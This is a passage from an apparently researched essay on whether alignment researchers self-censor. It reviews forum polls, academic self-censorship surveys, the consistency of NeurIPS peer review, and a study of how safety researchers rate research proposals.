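The groups also differed on whether deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, though reputation probably had little to do with it. On the forum, 84% agreed that they would. The panel was split almost evenly, and some panellists said the answer depended on how the AI was trained. Forum users had no obvious reason to feel pressure to be pessimistic about these tools. The panellists may have seen more complications because they had more technical knowledge.

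The polls would provide little evidence about alignment researchers even if every voter had been frank. CaML advertised them on LessWrong and to readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, and anyone with an EA Forum account could vote. A layperson's vote would count the same as that of a researcher at a leading AI company. Testing whether publicity changes what people say requires comparing similar people's answers to the same question, some given in private and others in public.

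### A survey of junior staff

*“Prestige Tax”* (James-Hartree, 2026), posted on the EA Forum on 17 April 2026, invited junior and mid-level staff at AI safety organisations to fill in an anonymous four-minute survey. The survey came from the Institute for Classical Dialogue, an independent organisation that designs procedures for improving discussion in research teams. James-Hartree wanted to know what people held back from saying, why, and whether this was a marginal problem or a serious obstacle to research.

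Nobody had surveyed this group about silence in such detail, and the questions are good ones, since it matters whether a junior researcher is keeping quiet about a technical objection, a basic question or a complaint about management. But the invitation was leading. The phrase "prestige tax" implies that prestige does harm, and the post went on to say that silence "likely functions as a significant information bottleneck" in AI safety and that managers' assurances about open doors are largely ineffective. Staff who already believed this were more likely to take part, and everyone who took part had just read only one side of the argument. The institute also has an interest in finding a problem, since it works on remedies.

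In the invitation, James-Hartree incorrectly wrote that 85% of employees had withheld important information from supervisors because they feared social consequences. The figure comes from *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), which was based on interviews with 40 full-time employees taking part-time MBA classes at one university. Thirty-four of them, or 85%, said they had felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses at least once. Fear of a negative label was the reason they mentioned most often, but it wasn't the only one. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

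The consultants and bankers in the 2003 study had been in their jobs for four years on average, and most employees anywhere would probably have kept quiet about something in that time. If 85% of junior AI safety staff also said they had kept quiet, they would resemble the people in that study, and the result would not show that prestige was a special problem in alignment research.

About a quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed could speak only to certain people or about certain issues, and most of these felt able to discuss particular tasks but not wider problems with the organisation. The most common forbidden subject was the poor performance of a colleague or boss. If AI safety organisations are similar, junior staff may find it easier to question an experiment than to say that the team's agenda is misguided. This is only a guess, because a disagreement about an agenda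 is technical but can also sound like criticism of the boss who chose it.

James-Hartree promised to share the combined results on the forum, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026. One possible reason is that few people took part, as the invitation got very little karma and its only comment was from James-Hartree, asking readers to pass it on.

### A survey that would settle more

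Besides conference authors, a better survey would cover former MATS participants, current and former staff of safety organisations, and people who once posted regularly on LessWrong and then stopped. Its organisers would take a random sample from each group, send several reminders and publish the response rates. People who answer only after the third reminder are probably more like those who never answer, so a large difference between early and late replies would suggest that the results misrepresent the people who didn't respond.

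Surveys of university staff offer ready-made questions about self-censorship, but almost everyone would probably say yes if asked whether they had ever kept quiet. The organisers would learn more by asking about the last idea or objection that a person decided not to post during the past year. They could ask whether it was a rough idea or a settled opinion that others would dislike, and whether the person shared it privately, published it elsewhere or dropped it. They could then ask which single change would have led the person to post it, such as a free afternoon, credit towards a job, permission to ignore the comments, or a pseudonym. Because a pseudonym wouldn't help someone who only lacked time, these options would separate the reasons for staying silent better than a box marked "fear of criticism".

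The survey should also repeat AE Studio's comparison, but ask respondents to estimate the percentage of colleagues who agree with a statement and to say whether they have shared their own opinion publicly, only with colleagues or with nobody. The silence that Kuran and Granovetter describe would be most visible among people who held a common opinion, thought it was rare and had told nobody. If hardly anyone fitted this description, pluralistic ignorance would be a poor explanation for the lack of public dissent.

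The EA Forum could test the effect of public voting by randomly assigning users to a poll that displayed their names or to one that didn't, and telling them which before they voted. Both groups would see the same wording and come from the same population. Howard expected people to choose anonymity simply because it took less effort, and random assignment would remove that choice. The forum would still have to check whether more people abandoned the named version, since the remaining voters might no longer be comparable.

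The experiment would need about 385 voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% agreement in one group and 40% in the other. CaML's polls averaged about 96 votes each. A poll of that size, split into two equal groups, would reliably detect only gaps of about 27 percentage points or more, so the forum would have to recruit far more voters or combine many polls.

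## What surveys of academic self-censorship show

Surveys of university staff have far more respondents than any survey of alignment researchers, and one compares what professors privately believe with how willing they are to say it. But nearly all the surveys cover moral and political controversy. A psychologist who fears colleagues will call her a bigot has a different problem from an alignment researcher who fears a long technical argument, so only some of the results are likely to apply to alignment.

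### Ten contested conclusions in psychology

For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues first interviewed 41 scholars about which research conclusions were taboo. Most answers involved genetic or evolutionary explanations for differences between groups, but the researchers chose ten statements on a range of subjects. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 American universities to take an anonymous online survey, and 470 answered at least some of it.

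The professors rated each statement from 0 to 100 on how confident they were that it was true, how reluctant they would feel to share their view in a professional setting such as a conference, and how strongly they thought scholars should be discouraged from testing it. The table gives the average ratings for five of the ten statements.

| Statement | Confidence that it is true | Reluctance to share one's view | Wish to discourage research |
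|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual coercion by men probably evolved because it gave some of them an advantage | 53 | 50 | 18 |
| Transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence | 54 | 47 | 11 |
| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 42 | 6 |
| Men and women differ psychologically because of evolution | 66 | 34 | 9 |
| Demographic diversity often worsens workplace performance | 21 | 26 | 9 |

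For each of the ten statements, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Their reluctance also ranged from none to extreme.

The average reluctance to discuss a statement is less informative than which professors were reluctant. Professors were least reluctant to discuss the claim about diversity and performance, but few of them believed it, so most would only have been expressing a popular opinion. On nine of the ten statements, professors who believed the statement were more reluctant to share their view, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. The exception was the statement that academia discriminates against Black people, where those who disbelieved it were more reluctant (a correlation of −0.56). In each case, reluctance was greater among people whose view was probably less welcome to their colleagues, as Loury's theory of self-censorship would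 predict.

This can distort what a field appears to think. Suppose 100 professors are evenly split on a claim, and 80% of its opponents but only 50% of its supporters express their view at conferences. Listeners would hear from 40 opponents and 25 supporters, and might conclude that about 62% of the field rejects the claim. Clark and colleagues did not observe any conferences, though. They measured reluctance to speak and called it self-censorship, but reluctant people sometimes speak anyway, and some may be reluctant because they don't know much about the subject.

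### Punishments that professors fear and support

Clark and colleagues also asked the professors how much they would risk various consequences by sharing their views on these topics, and later how strongly they would support action against a scholar who proposed a genetic or evolutionary explanation for gender or racial differences in areas such as education and careers. The table pairs the most similar items from the two sets of questions and shows the average answers, again on a scale from 0 to 100.

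| Consequence | Perceived risk to oneself | Support for doing it to the scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or shaming on social media | 64 | 11 |
| Ostracism | 55 | 15 |
| Insulting labels | 53 | 10 |
| Damage to hiring, promotion or other career prospects | 45 | 15 |
| Harm to students and colleagues by association | 41 | 5 |
| Dismissal | 18 | 6 |
| Normal scientific criticism | Not asked | 93 |

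The professors seem to have feared punishments that hardly any of them wanted to inflict. They also thought poorly of colleagues who start petitions to retract papers on moral grounds, rating them 26 on a scale from maximum contempt to maximum admiration. This looks like pluralistic ignorance, in which each professor overestimates how punitive the others are.

But a small minority can do a lot of harm. If one colleague in ten would ostracise you and you work with 20 people, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of them would. The question was about ostracism by "some peers", so a professor could rate the risk highly without misjudging anyone. Attacks on social media can also come from students or strangers, who were not surveyed. Clark and colleagues accept that the fear might be a reaction to the minority who do support punishment. They could have tested this by asking professors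 to guess how much support their colleagues would express, as AE Studio did with alignment researchers.

One of their conclusions is weaker than it sounds. They write that most professors hold beliefs that would increase their risk of dismissal if others found out. This conclusion relies on the roughly 60% who rated the risk above zero, and a rating of 1 out of 100 was enough to count. The average rating was only 18.

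Tenured professors, who are hard to fire, were about as reluctant to share their views as untenured ones. The two groups averaged 40.0 and 40.6, and they were about equally afraid of each consequence. Tenure may have made no difference because it doesn't protect against ostracism or insults. If so, secure funding might not make alignment researchers much more outspoken either.

### Larger surveys

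The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns and sues on behalf of free speech, emailed 112,510 faculty members at 55 American universities in spring 2024. *Silence in the Classroom* (Honeycutt, 2024) reports that 6,269 (5.57%) took part. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 27% said they fairly or very often felt unable to express an opinion because of how students, colleagues or administrators would respond, and 35% said they had recently toned down something they had written. Unlike in the psychology study, faculty without tenure reported more self-censorship than tenured faculty.

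How likely people were to self-censor depended on the setting. About 20% said they were likely, very likely or extremely likely to self-censor when choosing research topics. The figure was 27% for academic publications, 41% for talks and writing aimed at the public, and 56% for email, social media and other online settings. Some academics may therefore be more guarded on a public forum than in a journal. But the online category is broad, and a professor who avoids tweeting about Gaza may be willing to discuss reward functions on LessWrong.

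Few respondents reported direct pressure. About 85% said their administration never pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 78% said the same of other faculty. Only about 4% had ever been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their research. The fear may still be justified, because someone who avoids a risky topic gives nobody a reason to punish them.

The American Association of Colleges and Universities, working with the American Association of University Professors and the research organisation NORC, surveyed faculty between December 2023 and February 2024. *Academic Freedom and Civil Discourse in Higher Education*, published in 2025, reports that 53% of faculty were concerned about their ability to express what they, as scholars, believed to be correct statements about the world. It also reports that 36% had occasionally or often faced restrictions on what they could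 say in faculty and department meetings, but only 14% had faced them on their research topics or conclusions.

A newer survey, the James G. Martin Center's *The Scientific Mind* (2025), is closer to the concerns of technical researchers. It updates a 1988 survey of American scientists. Almost a quarter of respondents were concerned about being able to speak freely about their own areas of expertise, and this concern was more common among younger scientists. Only 59% affirmed the value of disseminating research that conflicts with the prevailing consensus. That is worrying if the other 41% would prefer such research to stay unpublished, but they may have thought that it depended on the quality of the research.

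Academics outside the United States report similar concerns. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2023 survey in New Zealand in which 48% of academics said they could not freely challenge their colleagues' consensus or offer a different view. About a quarter said they were not free to do the research of their choice. Both figures had risen since the previous year. The question about consensus could cover disagreements over methods as well as politics, but the academics felt least comfortable discussing race, colonialism, and sex and gender.

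### Is it worse than in the McCarthy era?

FIRE compares its result with a survey from the end of the McCarthy era, when American politicians and university authorities were investigating academics with suspected communist ties. In spring 1955, interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges (Tiede, 2022, *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind*). One question was whether they had recently toned down anything they had written because they worried it might cause too much controversy, and 9% said yes. FIRE repeated the question word for word in 2024 and 35% said yes, so FIRE (2024) announced that self-censorship was "four times worse" than at the height of the McCarthy era.

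This was at least fairer than the comparison in FIRE's *Faculty members more likely to self-censor today than during McCarthy era* (2023), which set the same 9% against the quarter of faculty who said they were very or extremely likely to self-censor. Those two figures come from different questions.

But the two groups of respondents still differ. The 1955 survey covered only social scientists, while FIRE contacted people in every department that taught undergraduates, mostly at elite private institutions and large state universities. The earlier respondents also had to answer a stranger face to face, at a time when legislators were asking professors about their friends' politics. Even the researchers felt unable to ask directly about left-wing views, and some professors who had toned down their writing may well have preferred not to say so. The survey also missed some of the people with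 the most to hide, because they were not on the faculty. Bunk's *No, We're Not in a New McCarthy Era* quotes the president of Yale announcing in 1949 that the university did not intend to hire communists.

Bunk also points out that professors now write far more than they used to, including emails and social media posts. This could greatly increase the share who answer yes, because toning down one sentence is enough for a yes. If professors have a 1% chance of toning down any given piece of writing, someone who writes 10 pieces in the relevant period has about a 10% chance of toning down at least one, and someone who writes 43 has a 35% chance. Professors writing about four times as much could therefore produce the whole increase without being any more cautious about each piece.

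If estimates of dismissals are roughly right, professors reported less caution when they were in more danger of being dismissed for their politics. The UnPopulist's *Defense of Campus Free Speech Doesn't Require Crying McCarthyism* makes a crude but deliberately conservative estimate that American four-year colleges dismissed about 344 academics for their politics between 1945 and 1955. FIRE's database has about 170 dismissals for 2014 to 2022, when there were far more academics, and some of those dismissals were unrelated to politics.

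Reported caution has probably still risen. The UnPopulist cites research by James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland in which the share of Americans unwilling to speak their minds rose from 14% in 1954 to 46% in 2020. History News Network's *Sociologists more worried today about academic freedom than in McCarthy era* describes an earlier survey by the sociologist Neil Gross, who questioned only social scientists, as the 1955 researchers had. About a third felt their academic freedom had been threatened, compared with a fifth in 1955. That increase is much smaller than the one FIRE found, though the question was different.

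The 1955 researchers had no earlier survey to compare with theirs and warned against treating their measure of apprehension as an absolute level. According to Tiede, two eminent reviewers read their book and reached opposite conclusions about whether McCarthyism had intimidated the profession. A first survey of silence among alignment researchers would also lack a baseline. If 30% said they had withheld an idea, that figure alone would not show whether they were unusually timid.

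### What people mean when they say yes

The American surveys of 2024 show how much the wording matters. FIRE asked whether people had "toned down" anything lately, and 35% said they had. AAC&U asked how often in the past few years they had "intentionally altered language" because they worried it might cause controversy, and 52% said occasionally or often. AAC&U finished collecting answers three weeks before FIRE began, so a change in the national mood is unlikely to explain the difference. AAC&U's sample also included two-year colleges, but its longer period and milder phrase probably account for much of the gap.

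Some of the questions also cover what many people would call good manners. Finley and Tiede's *Survey Instrument Academic Freedom and Civil Discourse in Higher Education*, which sets out AAC&U's questions, includes an item about avoiding divisive political topics with colleagues "in order to avoid discomfort". Two-thirds of faculty had done so. More than half had also avoided words that other faculty might find offensive.

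FIRE tried to exclude politeness by defining self-censorship as withholding views for fear of social, professional, legal or violent consequences. Honeycutt argues that respondents therefore did not confuse it with being polite or professional. But the social consequences in the definition include exclusion from social events, so it could cover someone who only wants to avoid an awkward social occasion. The 35% figure comes from a later question that mentions only controversy. An author who removed an insult, or an exaggerated claim that reviewers would have rejected, could truthfully answer yes. In the second case, expecting criticism would have improved the paper.

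The low response rates add to the uncertainty. AAC&U's *National Survey Finds Strong Faculty Support for Free Speech* gives a sample of 164,815 people, and NORC's *New Statistical Approach Helps Understand Faculty Experiences of Academic Freedom* (2025) reports that just over 8,400 of them, or about 5%, took part. Surveys by groups that don't do advocacy also have low response rates. Ithaka S+R's *Perceptions of Academic Freedom in Teaching*, part of a long-running national survey of instructors, had a response rate of 3.9%.

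Survey estimates of self-censorship depend on who chooses to respond. Suppose 20% of all faculty have toned down their writing. They will make up 33% of respondents if they are twice as likely as their colleagues to answer the survey, but 11% if fear makes them half as likely. Both are plausible, since a grievance can motivate people to respond and one professor told FIRE that it took two weeks to find the courage. Clark and colleagues compared their respondents with 300 randomly chosen members of the population they had surveyed and found them very similar in age, gender, rank and politics. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the two groups were equally fearful.

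Most of the sponsors also have a position to defend. FIRE's report focuses on conservative professors and mandatory diversity statements, while AAC&U emphasises state laws that restrict teaching about race and gender. The Martin Center's report describes diversity programmes as anti-meritocratic. The psychology study also had an author from FIRE. This is a good reason to rely on the tables more than the headlines, but it doesn't make the answers false. FIRE and AAC&U published their questions, so readers can check what people were agreeing to.

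Indirect questions can make it safer to answer honestly. In 1955, researchers asked professors questions such as whether they would fire a teacher who admitted to being a communist, instead of asking whether they were left-wing themselves. In another method, each respondent tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell what an individual's yes means. If 65% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the real share is about 30%.

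Indirect questions also make the results less precise. With 125 respondents, about as many as AE Studio had, a direct question would measure a true share of 30% to within about 8 percentage points, and the coin method to within about 17. The coin method also doesn't help reach people who never open the survey. Clark and colleagues suggest handing out unmarked paper questionnaires at conferences and collecting them in sealed envelopes, which might help with both problems.

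### When holding back is reasonable

The surveys count people who hold back, but holding back is sometimes the right decision. Clark and colleagues (2023) define scientific censorship as obstructing ideas "for reasons other than low scientific quality". They argue that scientists do much of this censoring themselves, often with good intentions. A mentor may warn a student off a topic to protect the student's career, and a reviewer may oppose a paper because it could harm a vulnerable group. Scientists also censor themselves to protect their reputations.

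Clark and colleagues are mostly worried about censorship but accept that its benefits may sometimes outweigh its harms. They think it may be reasonable to consider the harm before publishing research that raises the risk of nuclear war, pandemics or other existential catastrophes. Many alignment researchers would put some AI research in that category. A researcher with no fear of criticism might keep an idea private because it could help build more dangerous systems, while a colleague might withhold the same idea for fear of looking reckless. A survey that recorded only whether they had withheld it wouldn't distinguish between them.

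People who want to censor research with good intentions may still misjudge its harm. Clark and colleagues cite a 1948 survey in which 17% of male psychologists and 25% of female psychologists wanted to censor Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour. Some of them worried about its effect on the young and suggestible. Some evidence also suggests that people overestimate the harm that research will do. Clark and colleagues therefore propose asking forecasters to predict the harm from controversial studies and checking the predictions later. They would also compare the effects of retracting an inflammatory paper with those of publishing replies to it.

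One person's restraint may also encourage others to speak, as Habryka argued when he defended the ban on Achmiz. Surveys of self-censorship would count a blunt critic who learned to hold back, but not the people who joined the discussion as a result. Judging whether the restraint improved the discussion would require counting both.

People can also disguise moral objections as technical ones. In one experiment the article describes, ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to study discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but applied them inconsistently. A forum user who demands more evidence for an unwelcome conclusion may be doing the same, perhaps without realising it. Clark and colleagues also note that researchers who write weak papers may wrongly believe that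 reviewers have censored them.

### Fear of being wrong

None of these surveys directly measures the fear that a critic will find a mistake. Clark and colleagues asked professors to rate nine consequences, ranging from ostracism to physical violence, and technical criticism was not among them. The professors strongly supported normal scientific criticism, but they were judging what should happen to somebody else, and they may still dread criticism of their own work.

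FIRE's definition of self-censorship also excludes researchers who keep a draft private because answering questions about it would take a week. AAC&U defined academic freedom for its respondents as freedom from interference by politicians, trustees, donors or "other entities", so they probably didn't think of a colleague asking for a definition. The closest survey item may be FIRE's finding that 40% of faculty were somewhat or very worried about damaging their reputation because someone misunderstood them. This resembles Hadfield-Menell's complaint that people on LessWrong kept misunderstanding his paper, but FIRE's respondents could have been thinking of something unrelated to their research, such as a joke in a lecture.

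Surveys finding that a quarter or a third of professors censor themselves therefore don't establish that the same share of alignment researchers do. The psychology results are much less relevant to a half-finished proof than to opinions that other researchers might judge morally, such as the view that the risk of catastrophe is small or that working for a leading AI company is fine.

Alignment researchers could still borrow the design of the psychology study. They could interview colleagues to find ten contested claims, then ask a larger group whether they believe each claim and how reluctant they would be to share that view. The survey's list of feared consequences should include being proved wrong in public and having to spend days replying. If people on the unpopular side of a claim were much more reluctant than those on the popular side, fear for their reputation would be a likely explanation.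 If both sides were equally reluctant, the burden of answering critics would be more plausible, since it can fall on anyone who posts. The two explanations would be harder to separate if most of the active critics were on one side, because their opponents would then have both a less popular opinion and more questions to answer.

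## How well expert criticism separates good work from bad

Readers may benefit when a researcher withholds a paper because critics might find a mistake in it, if the paper does contain one. The case for a norm of demanding criticism therefore depends on how often critics can tell good work from bad.

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 ideas, 20 of them good, and judges 80% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones correctly. She passes 16 good ideas and 16 bad ones, and rejects 4 good ideas and 64 bad ones. Although she is usually right, half of the ideas she passes are bad, because she had four times as many bad ideas to misjudge. Her review is still useful, because it raises the share of good ideas from 20% of those she reads to 50% of those she passes, and only about 6% of the ideas she rejects are good.

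The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. The table assumes that both reviewers are right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The last row shows a single, more accurate reviewer.

| An idea passes if | Good ideas passed | Good ideas rejected | Bad ideas passed | Share of passed ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer approves | 16 | 4 | 16 | 50% |
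| Both reviewers approve | 13 | 7 | 3 | 80% |
| Either reviewer approves | 19 | 1 | 29 | 40% |
| One reviewer approves, who is right 95% of the time | 19 | 1 | 4 | 83% |

A stricter rule removes most of the bad ideas but also more of the good ones, and a looser rule keeps more of both. Only better judgement lets critics reject fewer good ideas and accept fewer bad ones.

Most forum posts don't need anyone's approval, but an author who drops an idea at the first serious objection gives every reader a veto. If ten readers independently judged a good idea, and each was right 80% of the time, the chance that at least one would wrongly object to it would be about 89%.

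### The same paper before two committees

In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested their reviewers by sending a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees each, without telling the committees about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compared the decisions on the 882 papers that were still under review when authors received their first comments.

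| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted the paper | 99 | 11% |
| Only one committee accepted it | 203 | 23% |
| Neither accepted it, or the authors withdrew it | 580 | 66% |

If the two committees had accepted the same share of papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on about 35% of the papers. They disagreed on fewer than that, but each still rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with 77% under a lottery.

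The finding that half the accepted papers would change is consistent with fairly competent reviewers. Two of the imaginary reviewers above, each right 80% of the time, would produce the same result. Each would accept 32 ideas out of 100, and the other would reject 16 of those. This doesn't prove that NeurIPS reviewers are right 80% of the time, since real papers don't divide neatly into good and bad and the committees accepted a smaller share of them.

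Some of the disagreement was harmless. When the organisers asked senior committee members about the split decisions, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper that could have gone either way. In another 45%, the member stood by their own committee, and in only 7% did the member think the other committee had been right. In some cases the more lenient committee had accepted a weak paper after missing an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other committee had found.

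The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. This suggests that a panel reviewing alignment research could reject clearly weak drafts more reliably than it could pick the draft most likely to start a new line of work.

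The results closely matched those of an earlier experiment. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the conference in 2014, had two committees review the same 170 or so of that year's 1,678 submissions. The committees disagreed on 26% of the papers. By 2021 the conference was receiving more than five times as many submissions, but its decisions were not clearly more or less consistent. Cortes and Lawrence later attributed about half of the variation in reviewers' recommendations to subjective opinion.

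The organisers had asked authors to answer both committees independently, but in 50 cases the authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores. Some told the organisers that they would not spend time on a detailed reply to the other one. This is what the simple posting-cost model predicts, since they answered critics only where an answer might help. It also weakens the experiment a little, because some committees decided without hearing a defence. The committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the others.

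Authors outside the experiment, whose papers went to only one committee, were 45% more likely to withdraw after seeing the first reviews than authors whose papers went to two. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the second chance encouraged authors in the experiment to continue. Some of the authors who withdrew probably gave up on papers that different reviewers would have accepted, since a paper rejected by one committee had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

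The authors could not judge their own work very well either. In a companion survey, the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 26%. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better about a third of the time. In the earlier example of 100 posts, the effort of replying screened out mainly weak work only if authors knew which of their ideas were good. These authors often didn't know, even though they were judging finished papers, which should be easier to assess than drafts.

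### The papers that journals turned away

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. In a 2015 study, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero tried to compare reviewers' decisions with what happened afterwards. They took 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004, and counted how often other researchers cited each one after it was published, whether in one of those journals or elsewhere.

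On average, the journals chose well. *分析科学同行评审的有效性* (2015), a summary by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports that manuscripts with lower reviewer scores later received fewer citations, and that manuscripts editors rejected without review received fewer than those they rejected after review. But the journals also rejected the 14 manuscripts that later became the most cited, 12 of them without review.

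The journals' rejection of all 14 papers is weak evidence of prejudice against the best work, because selective journals reject nearly everything. If they had accepted one manuscript in fifteen by lottery, they would still have missed all 14 about 38% of the time. The result suggests only that editors who were good at spotting ordinary weaknesses had little ability to recognise the most influential work.

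The European Association of Science Editors warns in *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), its digest of a study, that methods that raise the average quality of published research may also increase the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work.

A later study, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, supports the more favourable half of this picture. It compares rejected papers with the typical paper in the journals that eventually published them. The rejected papers did worse at 93% of journals and on average received only about 40% as many citations. This is good evidence of filtering, though an average can't show what happened to a few exceptional papers.

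Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since people also cite papers that are fashionable or wrong. A famous journal attracts citations to whatever it prints, which makes its choices look better than they were. Some rejected papers may have succeeded later because their authors used the reviewers' comments to improve them, in which case the criticism helped even though the verdict was mistaken.

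### Harsh experts and unusual proposals

Most of these manuscripts were finished research. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied short research proposals, which are closer to early-stage ideas. They recruited 142 researchers at an American medical school to score 150 proposals that the school had invited for research on endocrine disease. Each researcher rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them.

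Boudreau and colleagues compared the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's own publications. Evaluators gave lower scores when the match was closer, with a difference of about one point on the ten-point scale between the closest and most distant evaluators. Because evaluators received proposals at random, their expertise probably caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more problems. The pattern didn't fit the theory that evaluators favoured their own field or marked down rivals.

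Experts who score harshly can still judge accurately. Boudreau and colleagues had no independent measure of a proposal's quality, but they thought the specialists' ranking was more meaningful than the average of a larger, less expert group, especially for the best proposals. Harshness becomes a problem when specialists review some proposals but not others. Scoring by the closest experts alone would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places out of 150. On a forum, where readers choose what to comment on, a post in a field with many specialists may get harsher criticism than an equally good one on a subject few readers know.

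People who believe that reviewers punish originality often find the study useful, because highly novel proposals also scored lower. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and the proposal's format, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points below the least novel. The penalty came from the extremely novel proposals, while a little extra novelty raised the scores of more conventional ones.

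This result is much less secure than the one about expertise. Researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals, so the estimate depends on statistical adjustments, and without them the gap shrinks to about a quarter of a point. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjusted figure is better because adding more controls barely changed it. They also concede that very novel proposals might be worse on average. If most such proposals fail, reviewers who mark them down are partly filtering out bad work, but they also mark down the few that would have succeeded.

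### Ten safety researchers and 135 proposals

The best evidence on alignment research itself comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models could judge AI safety research proposals. This first required finding out what experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were.

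Four researchers independently scored the three proposals for each question, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. This let Baig and colleagues check how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of the other pair, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
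|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and discussion did not increase agreement. Agreement was clearly better than chance only among people who had discussed the proposals and were strongly confident in their judgement. They were that confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. A confident objection from someone who has talked the idea through therefore deserves more weight than a quick reaction, because a different reader might easily have reacted the opposite way.

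The researchers did have a difficult task. Claude had already discarded many weaker proposals, so some of the remaining ones may have been about equally good. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong worked out that each proposal got about ten minutes of a researcher's time, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Journal reviewers would normally spend much longer on a paper, though people voting on a forum post might not.

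For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. A stricter method, which used only pairs in which the same second researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs. Both figures come from unusually clear cases, so they are weak evidence of how often safety researchers agree in general.

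Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Open comments could resolve many of these disagreements, because the author or another reader can correct the mistake. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and another 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. An author could answer questions about those at length without changing anybody's mind.

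### When reviewers agree and are wrong

A high rate of agreement would not have proved that the researchers were right. If two people each choose the better of two proposals with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two reviewers each sort work into good and bad, are each right 80% of the time, and make mistakes independently, they will agree 68% of the time. They would agree just as often if each were wrong 80% of the time, so their rate of agreement alone doesn't show how accurate they are. In practice, mistakes are rarely independent. Two reviewers who trained in the same programme and share a false assumption could agree on everything that depends on it.

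Baig and colleagues looked for cases where people agree because they had no better standard. Nobody knows which of the proposals would have led to the most useful research, and safety work often concerns future systems that nobody can test yet. Relying on agreement is reasonable for testing a machine, but it leaves out the disputed proposals, which matter most when the concern is that a forum silences dissent. If nine experts reject an idea and one defends it, the count can't show whether the tenth is confused or has seen something the others missed.

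One could measure reviewers' accuracy better by funding a random selection of proposals, including some they disliked. A few years later, a separate group who hadn't seen the original scores would judge which projects had taught them the most. This would be slow and expensive, and the judges might share the reviewers' prejudices, but the rejected ideas would have had a chance to succeed.

### Does criticism reduce the number of ideas?

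The discussion so far has assumed that the ideas are the same whoever reviews them, but criticism might also affect how many ideas people have. The usual advice for brainstorming is to forbid criticism, on the theory that people who expect it keep their odder suggestions to themselves.

*The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, 2004) tested instructions about criticism on 91 groups of five students in Berkeley and Paris. Each group had twenty minutes to suggest ways of reducing traffic congestion. The researchers told some groups not to criticise each other's ideas, told others to "debate and even criticize" them, and gave the rest no special instructions. Afterwards, everyone privately wrote down any ideas they had held back and any new ones.

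In both countries, groups told to debate produced significantly more ideas than groups given no special instructions. If fear of criticism were always a serious obstacle to having ideas, they should have produced fewer. Nemeth and colleagues suggest that permission to criticise may have made people less anxious, because an objection no longer seemed like a personal insult.

The comparison with the no-criticism groups was much closer. The debating groups did not produce significantly more ideas during the discussion in either country or in both combined. They scored significantly higher only when the researchers pooled the countries and added each person's private ideas to a quarter of the group's total. That test seems to have treated members of the same group as separate cases even though they shared most of their score, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. The experiment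 is therefore stronger evidence that inviting criticism did no harm than that it worked better than forbidding it.

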